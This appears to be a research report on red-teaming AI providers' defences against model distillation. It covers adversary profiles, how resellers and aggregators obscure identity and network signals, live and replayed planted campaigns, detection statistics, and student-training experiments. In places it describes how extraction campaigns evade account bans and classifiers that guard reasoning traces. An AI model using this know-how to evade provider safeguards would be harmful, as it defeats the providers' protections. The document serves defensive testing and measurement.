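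Later campaigns were much larger. In June 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June through 25,000 fake accounts. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At the peak rate, an adversary would match the February total in under six days. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods and are hard to reconcile unless the campaign grew very quickly in the summer or the first count missed much of it.

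These figures are one company's accusations against its competitors, and they could be too high or too low. They may include traffic unrelated to training, since Anthropic says that one network of over 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. They also leave out everything Anthropic failed to notice. RAND warns that estimates based on detected operations systematically understate what advanced attackers do. This matters here because an exercise is meant to imitate a covert adversary, and all the published figures describe adversaries that a provider caught.

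### Routes to the teacher

How an adversary accesses the teacher model determines what the provider can see. CNAS sorts the evidence into prompt content, customer identity, the network a request comes from, and the customer's behaviour over time.

With a direct account, the adversary buys access from the developer under a real or false name. The developer sees nearly all four kinds of evidence, though a false name weakens the second kind. But each developer sees only its own traffic, so if the adversary splits a campaign evenly among three developers, each sees only a third of it.

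Cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure also serve frontier models. The cloud company sees nearly all of the traffic, while the model's developer may see little or none. Amazon, for example, promises customers that it does not share their prompts and outputs with model developers. This protects honest businesses, but it also means that a developer's detection system may never receive the traffic.

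Aggregators offer one connection to many companies' models. Application developers use them for convenience and to find the best price. An aggregator can present its own credentials and network address to the model's host instead of the customer's, and it spreads requests over several hosts, so no single host sees them all. The aggregator holds records that could identify the customer but has no obligation to share them. Some aggregation software runs on the user's own machines. By itself, this software doesn't hide the user's identity or network address, but there is no third-party aggregator whose records could be requested.

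Resellers sell unauthorised access, often to people in countries the developer does not serve. They replace the customer's identity and network with their own, and they mix an adversary's requests with ordinary translation and programming work, which makes the adversary's pattern of use harder to pick out. CNAS found one reseller that lists a "ban cost" among its routine operating expenses. Resellers can't hide the prompts, because the model needs them to answer.

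Internazionale reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live conversations with their own customers through Claude and trained on the replies. CyberScoop adds that the customers did not know. This method would make the prompts look natural, and so harder to detect, and would give a company with a popular chatbot an almost unlimited supply of them. The prompts are free and varied, so they suit an adversary seeking general ability more than one that needs 50,000 hard problems in a narrow field.

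An exercise that tests only direct accounts will therefore overstate how much the provider can see. The evaluators need the operator's consent to include a cloud platform. Buying from a reseller would fund the trade and might involve stolen credentials, and the evaluators have no good reason to do it, because the provider can issue the collecting team with accounts that conceal the same things a reseller would.

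### Three profiles

The table gives starting values for three adversaries. These values are judgements, scaled to public cases where such cases exist, and an institution with better intelligence should replace them. The costs assume 15,000 tokens per request and $10 per million tokens, or 15 cents a request.

| | Small group | Well-funded company | State-backed laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | 5 people, 3 months | 50 people, 6 months | 200 people, a year or more |
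| Nearest RAND grade | Between OC2 and OC3 | Between OC3 and OC4 | Between OC4 and OC5 |
| Data budget | 100,000 prompts, mostly public | 2 million, many written for the purpose | 20 million, some from its own users |
| Query budget | 300,000 requests | 20 million | 200 million |
| Cost of requests | $45,000 | $3 million | $30 million |
| Routes | Direct accounts, one aggregator | Also cloud platforms and resellers | All of these at once, through many intermediaries |
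| Base model | A mid-sized open-weight model | The best open-weight model or its own | Its own large model |
| Training | Fine-tuning, a little reinforcement learning | Both, at scale | Both, with far more compute |
| Scaled to | R1's fine-tuning data | MiniMax's 13 million exchanges | The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba |

All three adversaries should have the interface profile of the deployed API, since they are customers of the same product. If large businesses get richer outputs than individuals, the company and the laboratory should get the richer outputs too, because either could pose as a large business.

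The last column is the least certain. Alibaba is a commercial company, so its alleged campaign shows what a large firm can do, and a state that made distillation a priority could do more. State backing also doesn't always bring the chips and skilled researchers assumed in this column. An intelligence service without a serious AI laboratory might collect as much data as the third column allows but be no better at training a model than the adversary in the first.

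Which profile matters most depends on what the institution wants to learn. A developer protecting a commercial lead would naturally choose the company, and an institute worried that criminals could acquire a dangerous skill would choose the small group. A body checking an agreement on AI training would want the laboratory, with a longer deadline and far less compute, because the agreement would restrict training.

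### What secrecy costs the adversary

A covert adversary gets less for its money than an ordinary customer because it pays intermediaries and loses prepaid credit when the provider closes an account. Suppose the company in the table pays 25% above the list price and loses a fifth of its spending to closures. Its $3 million then buys 12.8 million answers, while an ordinary customer would get 20 million. The shortfall would hardly affect a student that gets most of its improvement from the first million answers. Wildeford and Bearman judge that the companies went ahead because the expected cost was trivial compared with the value of what they extracted.

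The extra cost may be even lower for a state. RAND notes that governments build infrastructure for covert operations once and use it many times, so each further operation costs far less than building the infrastructure did. Evaluators who budget for the third profile as if it had to build everything for this one campaign will make it too weak.

Secrecy probably causes an adversary more delay and inconvenience than expense. If it spreads its requests thinly, it has to wait longer for the responses, and some uses of the teacher become difficult. Lambert considers it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude as a live grader during reinforcement learning, because its access was so widely scattered. The evaluators should decide in advance whether their adversary can use the teacher as a live grader. An adversary that depends on unreliable accounts probably can't do so at scale.

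Real adversaries have also been fairly careless. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. A collecting team of security professionals who avoid such mistakes may be more covert than the companies it is meant to imitate. That is reasonable if the exercise imitates a state-backed adversary, but it may overestimate how careful a company in a hurry would be.

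### Too weak or too strong

Testing against an adversary that is too weak produces false confidence, which Libon and colleagues consider worse than having no defence because it can keep people from looking for a better one. The most common way to make the adversary too weak is to hold the test team to a fixed plan. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A team that needs written approval for every change of tactics is imitating a much slower adversary.

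Making the adversary too strong also causes problems. If the evaluators grant it unlimited requests, perfect secrecy and a superb research staff, every defence will fail, and the provider won't learn which ones are worth keeping. The results might also lead the provider to shut out thousands of honest customers to stop an adversary that doesn't exist.

Testing only the strongest adversary gives an upper limit on the number of answers the others could collect, but it may not give one on their gain, because a state-backed laboratory with a good model of its own also has a high $B$. Suppose the laboratory would score 70 without the teacher and 74 with it, while the company would go from 55 to 64 and the small group from 45 to 50. An institution that had tested only the laboratory would see a gain of four points and conclude that distillation adds little, even though the company would gain nine.

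Those numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that an end to distillation would hurt China's independent laboratories more than its big technology companies, because the big companies have valuable data of their own. The small group has the most to learn from the teacher, but it lacks the compute and experience to make full use of the answers. If so, a mid-strength rival may gain the most, and an institution that can afford only one full exercise should probably imitate the well-funded company.

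## Testing how much data can be collected before it is stopped

The collection test measures how many useful answers an adversary gets from the teacher while the provider tries to stop it. Evaluators can run the test live or as a replay. In a live test, a team sends real requests to the deployed model, and the provider's monitoring staff don't know that the campaign is a test. In a replay test, evaluators insert invented records of a campaign into a copy of past traffic and check whether the provider's detection systems find them.

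CNAS recommends that an industry forum commission penetration tests of its members' platforms, in which authorised attackers look for weaknesses. No provider appears to have published rules for testing distillation this way, so evaluators have to adapt the rules that security testers already use.

### Live collection

Before a live test, the provider approves a set of accounts that match the chosen adversary's profile. The team sends its prompts over weeks or months and records every request and answer. When the provider blocks an account, the team reacts as that adversary would, within its budget. The monitoring staff do their normal work throughout, and afterwards the evaluators compare the team's records with what the staff found.

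A live test covers people as well as software. A detector may flag a campaign on its second day, but the adversary can keep collecting data if the alert then waits in a queue for nine days. CNAS notes that cloud companies divide this work among security, trust and safety, and commercial teams, which can make it hard for anyone to bring all the information together. Replaying traffic through the detection software would not reveal that problem.

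A live team can also learn from its failures, as real adversaries do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 trial requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. OpenAI found that one type of extraction succeeded 0.2% of the time under its newer defences. At that rate, 12,000 different attempts would produce about 24 successes, and an adversary may need only one that it can repeat.

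The main drawback of live tests is that they are slow and expensive, so there will be few of them. If the provider catches a three-month campaign on its fourth day, we can't tell from that one campaign whether the defences are excellent or the team was unlucky.

### Campaigns inserted into recorded traffic

A replay test is much cheaper to repeat. The evaluators might take 60 days of stored traffic and add 500,000 invented requests from 200 invented accounts, with payment details, network addresses and times. They then run the detection systems over the combined record in date order, so no system can use information from later days.

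Testers can repeat the exercise with campaigns of different sizes. Suppose the provider's detection systems catch 19 of 20 campaigns of 5 million requests, 11 of 20 campaigns of 500,000, and 2 of 20 campaigns of 50,000. The provider then knows that an adversary who needs only 50,000 answers will usually get them.

But an invented campaign can't change in response to the provider's blocks. If the provider would have closed an account on the third day, none of that account's later activity would have happened. The evaluators can stop each account at its first block, but they then have to guess how quickly the adversary would have replaced it.

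Detectors may also flag the invented records because they look artificial. Real accounts have failed payments, abandoned projects and other irregularities, and a detector might react to their absence. To check for this, the evaluators can invent some honest customers by the same method. If the detectors flag those too, they are reacting to signs that the records were invented rather than to signs of distillation.

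The recorded traffic leaves out customers whose contracts forbid the provider to store their requests, and it may leave out everything sent through cloud platforms. It probably also contains real campaigns that nobody noticed, so investigators should look at each apparent false alarm before counting it as an error. Because the traffic includes real customers' prompts, the provider's staff should run the test on the provider's machines and give outside evaluators only the scores and the invented records.

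A provider with the resources for both should use replay tests to cover many campaign sizes and access routes, then run one or two live tests where the defences look weakest in replay. The live tests also supply the student's training data. An outside institute with no access to stored traffic can run only live tests.

### Permission and safety in a live test

A live team needs written authority because much of what it imitates may be illegal. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials to access US platforms may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a trade-secret claim over distillation very unlikely to succeed under current law, but says that using false identities or otherwise getting around access limits could support a civil or criminal claim.

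The authorisation should name the people, accounts, dates and permitted conduct, and be signed by someone who can bind the provider. It covers only the provider's own systems. The provider can't permit the team to use a stolen payment card or deceive a bank, so the team should pay with real money through accounts that the provider has labelled in a sealed list.

A cloud company that serves the model has to give separate consent. It should agree in advance which records of the test accounts it will release, since its privacy promises may otherwise prevent it from sharing any. If it refuses, the evaluators should report access through that company as untested and not assume that the developer's results apply there.

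The team also has to avoid harming real customers. It should write or license its prompts rather than reuse real users' conversations, as some adversaries have, and cap its request rate so that it does not slow the service for others. When the provider bans a whole network of suspicious accounts, it might also ban honest customers who share an address range with the team. Somebody who knows about the test should therefore review any mass closure that includes test accounts before it takes effect.

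That person belongs to a small control group, which might consist of a senior executive, a lawyer, an engineer who can confirm within minutes whether an account belongs to the test, and one contact at each cloud partner. Everyone else should work as usual. If management announces a test for sometime this year, staff may pay closer attention or dismiss a real attack as the test. Staff should be told to treat every campaign as real.

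The control group also has to stop false reports from leaving the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both share technical clues about distillation campaigns with other AI developers, and Anthropic also shares them with the authorities. Without a check, the monitoring staff could warn other developers about an attacker that does not exist, or blame a real company for the team's activity.

The collected answers are a distillation dataset, and a valuable one if the test goes well. The team should store them as securely as the provider stores its own training data, use them only for the training test, and delete both the answers and the student model on an agreed date.

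The evaluators should write the stopping rules before the first request. A live test ends when any of these happens:

- The team reaches its query budget or deadline.
- The provider has closed every account, and the team has failed to regain access within an agreed time.
- The test harms a real customer or slows the service.
- A real attack needs the monitoring staff's full attention.
- The team obtains material too dangerous to hold, such as working attack code outside the agreed scope.

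The first two endings give a complete result. The others cut the test short, so the evaluators can report only a minimum. If a real attack interrupts the team after it has gathered 300 million tokens, a covert adversary could have collected at least that many.

### The four classes of signal

Intermediaries such as resellers and aggregators weaken some of CNAS's four kinds of evidence more than others.

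| Signal | What it includes | What an intermediary can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the request asks for and what the model returns | Little: the request still has to reach the company running the model |
| Identity | Name, email, payment method, age of the account | Substitute its own details or purchased ones |
| Network | Internet address, type of connection, match with the registered country | Substitute its own network |
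| Behaviour | Volume over time, repeated templates across accounts, sudden moves to a new model | Mix it with other customers' requests or split it among several hosts |

Prompts are the evidence that intermediaries obscure least, but they are also the easiest to mistake for honest work. The Frontier Model Forum warns that each common method of distillation has benign uses. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which seems harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Recognising that pattern requires evidence of how accounts behave, which intermediaries make harder to see.

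Replay tests can show how much a provider's detection depends on each signal. The evaluators insert the same campaign several times, first with all its details visible, then with its identity and network details replaced by an intermediary's, and then with the traffic also mixed among other customers' requests. Suppose the provider catches 95% of direct campaigns but only 30% of those that pass through an intermediary. The provider should treat 30% as its result, rather than the 62.5% average, because a determined adversary will use the route that is caught less often.

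### What to measure

The most important measure is the number of useful tokens the team gathers. A token is useful if it could improve the student, so the evaluators leave out refusals, duplicates, wrong answers and text the provider has spoiled. They should count reasoning traces, summaries and final answers separately, because a defence may protect only one of them.

The test should count all the data collected by the end of the campaign, including data collected after the first block. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. A test that ended at the first ban would have missed any data collected through the second pool.

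To measure time to detection, the exercise should record how long it takes, from the team's first request, for a system to raise an alarm, for the provider to restrict an account, and for the provider to recognise that the accounts belong to one campaign. A long gap between the alarm and the restriction suggests that the provider needs more investigators or clearer authority to act, rather than a better detector.

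The faster the developer closes accounts, the more accounts the adversary needs. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic closed some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, each account averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day, or about 70 in two hours. At that pace, an adversary that wanted a million exchanges would need about 14,000 accounts if each lasted two hours, or about 400 if each lasted three days.

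The cost of regaining access covers the money and delay of replacing a blocked account. If each replacement costs an illustrative $10, the 14,000 short-lived accounts cost $140,000, which nearly doubles a bill of $150,000 for the exchanges themselves. The 400 longer-lived accounts cost $4,000. Providers can also raise the cost by charging for blocked requests. 许 reports that Anthropic has done this since 24 September 2026, as long as the safeguard that blocks the request wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of honest requests.

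The evaluators also need to know how many of the team's accounts the provider linked. If it finds and closes 40 of 100 accounts, the other 60 can keep collecting data. In February Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. Links can also be wrong or misleading. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because one reseller network may serve several laboratories. The evaluators should therefore report both the share of the team's accounts that the provider found and the share of accounts in the provider's suspected campaign that belonged to the team.

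Finally, the testers have to count the honest users whom the provider blocks. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifier for detecting attempts to extract reasoning has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even with a rate that low, most blocked requests could be honest if attacks are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are extraction attempts and the classifier catches 900 of them. If it also blocks 0.1% of the other 999,000 requests, it blocks 999 honest ones, which is slightly more than half of all the requests it blocks.

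The figure also covers only the classifier's errors, not the honest customers who lose their accounts when a provider closes a suspected network. A live test provides little evidence about either error, because the team contains no honest customers. The evaluators should review a sample of real blocks by hand and oversample the customers most likely to resemble distillers, such as researchers running large benchmarks or companies labelling data. Counting appeals isn't enough, because some customers will go to a competitor instead of appealing.

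### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic's October 2026 account of its newer defences describes three layers: restrictions on which accounts and models can reuse or alter earlier reasoning, classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and tighter usage limits and charges for accounts that keep trying. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Some honest developers have had to change their software as a result.

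The reported fall of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest is based on "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which Anthropic says is now 10 to 100 times lower (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). According to 日本時事新聞, the figure covers Anthropic's own platform. An adversary might therefore get 99% less reasoning from that platform and still collect ordinary answers there, or move to a cloud service that the figure leaves out.

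In September, OpenAI disclosed a single campaign targeting its models' hidden reasoning, which it traced back to the first week of July. At the peak, on 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, as 日本時事新聞 reports. That figure counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It averages about four requests per user, so a limit on requests per account would probably not have caught the campaign, and the provider had to connect the accounts.

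OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that the company offered no hard evidence for this. Outsiders cannot easily check such an attribution. Evaluators who plant a campaign know who sent each request, so they can also score whether the provider blames the right adversary.

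OpenAI's November report has more recent figures. 日本時事新聞 says that OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, far more than before the summer. The increase might be due to better detection, more attackers or both. The report does not say how many honest requests the new defences block.

### What a provider cannot observe

A provider can count only the extraction it detects, so it can't tell from a fall in that count how much it still misses. Suppose distillers take 120 billion tokens before a new defence is introduced, and the provider detects 100 billion of them. Afterwards it detects 1 billion, but some distillers have moved to a route it can't monitor, and the undetected amount has risen from 20 billion to 40 billion. The provider reports a 99% fall, although total extraction has fallen by only 66%, from 120 billion tokens to 41 billion.

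No public evidence shows that this has happened to Anthropic, but it is a realistic possibility. 许 reports Anthropic's warning that attackers can switch to less protected models if other companies do not strengthen their defences. A defence that makes reasoning harder to extract should also work against some campaigns that nobody has noticed.

Planted campaigns help the provider estimate how much real extraction it misses, because the evaluators know how many there are and how much data each collected. Suppose the provider finds 60% of the planted tokens and 30 billion tokens of real extraction. If real campaigns are as easy to find as planted ones, the true total is about 50 billion, and 20 billion went unnoticed.

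That condition probably won't hold exactly. Evaluators tend to model planted campaigns on the ones providers have caught, which were presumably easier to catch than the rest. At least some of the planted campaigns should therefore be designed by people who know the adversary's goals and resources but have not seen the detection systems or helped build them.

### How many campaigns to plant

Catching every planted campaign does not prove that the provider would catch every real one. If the true miss rate is $m$ and the campaigns are independent, the provider catches all $n$ of them with probability $(1-m)^n$. To find the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, the evaluators set this probability to 5%. For 20 campaigns,

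$$(1-m)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%.$$

A provider that catches all 20 campaigns could therefore still miss about one in seven. If it catches 19, the upper limit on the share it misses rises to about 22%. It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to bring that limit below 5%, and 299 out of 299 to bring it below 1%. Few institutions could run 59 live campaigns, but a replay test could include several hundred.

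The calculation assumes that the campaigns are independent trials. If the evaluators run five different designs four times each, and every copy of a design succeeds or fails together, they have only five independent trials. The limit is then about 45%, even if the provider catches all 20 campaigns. Variety in the planted campaigns therefore matters as much as their number. The evaluators should also define "caught" in advance, for example as the provider closing at least 80% of the accounts before the team has gathered 50 million useful tokens.

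If a provider misses 14% of campaigns, those campaigns can collect much more than 14% of the data, because a campaign that nobody notices can run for much longer. Suppose the provider stops 86 of 100 campaigns after 50 million tokens each, and the other 14 collect a billion each. The missed campaigns then account for 14 billion of the 18.3 billion tokens, or 77%.

### How much a 90 to 99% cut leaves

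If the later defences had cut the 150 to 400 billion tokens estimated for the February campaigns by 90 to 99%, between 1.5 billion tokens (1% of 150 billion) and 40 billion tokens (10% of 400 billion) would have remained. DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set, estimated at 6.4 billion tokens, falls within that range.

This is only a rough guide, because the February estimate includes every token in the exchanges, while Anthropic's percentage counts only extracted reasoning.

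The later campaigns were also much larger to begin with. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Under the February estimate's assumptions, those would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, and cutting that by 90 to 99% would leave 15 to 380 billion.

Reducing the amount of data distillers can collect by some percentage only slows them down, so the value of the reduction depends on how long the adversary can wait. If an adversary could previously collect a useful dataset in a week, it would need ten weeks after a 90% cut and nearly two years after a 99% cut. A commercial rival with a four-month deadline could accept the first delay but not the second. An adversary trying to get around a decades-long limit on AI training could wait out either.

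## Testing how much a student model gains

In the training test, the evaluators train several copies of the same starting model on different data, including the answers the collecting team gathered, and compare their scores. Each copy is an arm of the experiment, as in a medical trial.

### Choosing the students

The main student should start from the base model in the adversary's profile. The evaluators should also train a smaller model from the same family, because it takes less compute and they can repeat the training many times. They should add a model from a different family in case the main student has quirks that affect the result.

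A student model that is too small may gain nothing from data that would help the adversary, so a team that trains only a small student might wrongly judge the data worthless. Javaheri and colleagues trained students on a teacher's answers to a curated set of 1,000 difficult questions. The average score of a student with 7 billion parameters on three mathematics tests rose from 70.0% to 79.6%. A student with 0.5 billion parameters, which learned from a weaker teacher, went from 35.6% to 35.0% on the one test reported for it.

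The student may also have learned from the teacher already. Text written by frontier models is common on the web, and some developers of open-weight models may have distilled frontier models on purpose. The new data then repeats what the student has already learned, so the gain looks small. One warning sign is that the student calls itself by the teacher's name before it trains on the new data. Another is that, also before this training, it predicts the teacher's newest answers much more easily than equally good answers from another model. A third is that its score barely moves with even the first batch of teacher data. None of these is proof. For example, a model can pick up a famous name from ordinary web pages.

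Testing an older student as well, one released before the teacher, helps to interpret a small gain. Suppose the older student gains 12 points and the current one gains 3. The 3-point gain is the right figure for an adversary who would start from the current model today. The 12-point gain shows that training on the teacher's outputs can considerably improve a model that has not already been trained on them, though the older student may have gained more partly because it was weaker and had more room to improve.

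### Fixing the token allowance

The natural amount of data to train the student on is whatever the collecting team obtained. The evaluators should also train students on smaller portions of it, say 5% and 20%, to see where the gain levels off.

In *ReAD*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison with open models. They distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one using 20 million, 80 million and 150 million tokens, with each run targeting one of eight abilities, such as mathematics, coding or tool use. The abilities that improved most gained more between 20 million and 80 million tokens than between 80 million and 150 million, while the damage to the other abilities grew. Evaluators should therefore test several skills besides the one they care about, because an adversary might not want a student that is better at coding but worse at following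 instructions.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to give each arm the same number of tokens or the same number of prompts. Suppose a full reasoning trace has 10,000 tokens and the summary that customers see has 1,000. With 100 million tokens each, a student learning from summaries would see 100,000 problems, while one learning from full traces would see only 10,000. The student learning from summaries might score higher just because it saw more problems. A better design gives both students the same prompts and reports the token counts separately.

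### The four arms

All the arms start from the same base model and use the same prompts, except where the API arm lacks answers because the provider stopped the team.

| Arm | What the student learns from | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Its own attempts, through reinforcement learning | Against the untrained student: what the adversary can achieve by itself |
| Open-weight teacher | Answers from the most useful open model, then reinforcement learning | Against no teacher: what a freely available teacher adds |
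| API | The answers the collecting team actually got, then reinforcement learning | Against the better of the two arms above: what access to the frontier model adds |
| Full output | The frontier model's complete reasoning and answers, then reinforcement learning | Against the API arm: what the provider managed to withhold |

In the gap-recovered formula, the student's score comes from the API arm, and the best alternative is the better score from the first two rows. In the earlier worked example, these scores are 64 and 58, so access to the frontier model adds 6 points.

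The full-output arm is more informative if the evaluators run it twice. One student gets complete outputs for only the prompts that the collecting team got answered, and another gets them for the adversary's whole list. If these students score 68 and 71, the API's summaries and other restrictions on the text lowered the adversary's score by 4 points, and the provider's account closures lowered it by another 3.

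Only the provider can supply complete outputs. An outside institute without the provider's help can approximate the comparison by training one student on an open-weight teacher's full reasoning and another on summaries of that reasoning. The full-output score is only a rough upper bound, because a weak student may find long, sophisticated reasoning too hard to imitate and could learn more from the summaries.

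For a fair comparison, the no-teacher arm should get extra reinforcement learning that uses at least as much compute as the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter student on a billion tokens takes about $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Generating a token and then learning from it takes roughly eight operations per parameter, so with the same compute the student could generate and learn from another 750 million tokens, or 150,000 attempts of 5,000 tokens each.

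But the teacher's answers also cost $10,000, for a billion tokens at $10 per million. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, the same money would buy about $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, 27 times as many as the fine-tuning took. An adversary who did without the API could afford about 4 million extra attempts. Evaluators should match compute when the adversary's compute is capped, as it would be under an agreement limiting AI training. Otherwise they should match spending.

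### Training in two stages

Every student needs reinforcement learning, including those that have already learned from a teacher. The best public evidence for this is the September 2026 study by Javaheri and colleagues, who trained eight students from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Most learned from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had gone through reinforcement learning. Each student made a single pass through the data, which contained one teacher answer per question. Reinforcement learning used the same questions.

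They tested the students on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on Minerva Math and MATH500, which contain competition problems. The table gives the average of the three scores for the five students that received both kinds of training.

| Student | Untrained | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
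| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

The Llama student's result depended on when it was tested. Straight after distillation, it scored 4.5 points below the student trained with reinforcement learning alone, but after reinforcement learning it scored 6.2 points above that student. An evaluator who tested only after distillation would have concluded that the adversary was better off without a teacher.

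The benefit was much smaller for the Qwen students, at 0.5 to 1.3 points. In further tests on Qwen models, Javaheri and colleagues found that learning from a teacher first made no difference to results after reinforcement learning. They suspect this is because Qwen models can improve during reinforcement learning even when the rewards have little to do with correct answers. Evaluators can check for this by training one student with random rewards. If its score still rises, the training is bringing out skills the model already had, and the model is a poor choice for measuring what a teacher adds.

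All the tests were in mathematics. The researchers lacked the computing power to put students above 3 billion parameters through both distillation and reinforcement learning. For a Llama student with 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning alone raised the average score from 16.1% to 64.7%, while distillation alone raised it to 36.6%. Nobody ran the two together on this student, so we don't know whether the teacher would have added anything to reinforcement learning. The teacher was also an open model, so the table compares the open-weight-teacher arm with the no-teacher arm and doesn't measure what a frontier model would add.

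### Pass@k and the student's ceiling

Researchers measure the range of problems that a student can solve at least occasionally with pass@k, the probability that it solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@k, evaluators collect $n$ answers to a question, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how likely a random selection of $k$ answers is to include a correct one:

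$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Javaheri and colleagues collected 256 answers to each question and calculated pass@k for $k$ up to 128. If a student gets a question right in 2 of 256 attempts, its pass@1 is 0.8%, but its pass@128 is 75%. At high $k$, pass@k gives a rough upper limit on what the student can do. The questions must be hard to guess, since a student choosing at random among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 128 attempts.

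The share of problems a student solves at least once in 128 tries (pass@128) can rise more than its first-try accuracy (pass@1). Suppose a student trained by reinforcement learning always solves 60 of a test's 100 problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 and pass@128 are both 60%. A distilled student can solve 80 of the problems, but succeeds on each only 65% of the time, so its pass@1 is 52% and its pass@128 is 80%. Its first-try accuracy is lower, but further reinforcement learning could make it more reliable on all 80 problems. If it learns to solve each of them 90% of the time, its pass@1 will rise to 72%.

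The mathematics of the two methods suggests why this happens. Let $p_T(y)$ and $p_S(y)$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to an answer $y$. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers approximately minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_y p_T(y) \log \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}.$$

If the teacher sometimes uses a method that the student almost never would, $p_S(y)$ is tiny and the fraction is huge. Training therefore pushes the student to give some probability to everything the teacher does. The student spreads its probability so widely that some falls on wrong answers, which lowers its first-try accuracy.

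Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the student has already tried, so it can concentrate on one method that works and neglect the others. Javaheri and colleagues prove that one common form of reinforcement learning amounts to minimising the same formula with the two distributions swapped and with an imaginary teacher that strongly favours correct answers. They say that using this proof to explain the observed pass@k scores is speculative.

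### Too little tuning

A training team can get a misleading result if it settles for the first recipe it tries. In the same study, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 70.0% before training and 80.1% after training with its usual teacher. When the researchers used Qwen3-14B, a newer model, as the teacher instead, the student scored 54.4%. A team that had tried only the newer teacher would have reported that distillation makes the student worse. Some of the drop may have come from the test, because it cut answers off at 2,048 tokens and newer reasoning models often write more than that.

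A badly tuned baseline causes the opposite error, making distillation look more useful than it is. Javaheri and colleagues compared three existing models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. The one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.4%, and two trained with reinforcement learning scored 85.1% and 93.6%. Distillation looks about six points better or two points worse, depending on which team's reinforcement-learning model is the baseline.

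Too little tuning often shows in the results. An arm may score below the untrained model, its score may still be rising when training stops, or its best setting may be the highest or lowest value tried. The evaluators should give each arm the same number of trial runs and choose its settings using practice questions, saving the real test for the end. If someone has published a better score for the same base model, they should try that recipe too.

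Reading the students' answers also helps. Distillation beat reinforcement learning for only one of the eight students, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which scored 84.7% after distillation and 79.3% after reinforcement learning. This model often wrote computer code and then invented the code's output. Reinforcement learning made it do this more often, while distillation stopped it because the teacher never wrote code. The improvement is real, but an adversary might have achieved it without a teacher, by training on a few hundred examples written by people.

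### Anthropic's own training test

At least one developer has run part of this experiment on riskier skills than mathematics. Section 5.1.1 of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a test of the company's defences against distillation. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement in coding, cyber-offence or biology. The student is tested on agentic tasks, which it works through in many steps, using tools.

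Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its production systems and measured how much its defences reduced the resulting improvement. The defences clearly reduced it in coding and cyber-offence, but the results in biology were mixed. Neither rud.is nor thezvi's long review in *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores, so an outsider working from these accounts cannot calculate the gap recovered or tell how large a "clear" reduction was.

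The test's main strength is its choice of skills, which a government institute would care about far more than school mathematics. Production transcripts are also more realistic than answers generated in a laboratory. They may still differ from what an adversary would collect, because an adversary, unlike most customers, chooses prompts for their training value.

The threshold of 10,000 transcripts seems cautious. Interconnects described the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek as "only scratching the surface" on the scale of training a language model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because one agentic transcript may contain dozens of exchanges.

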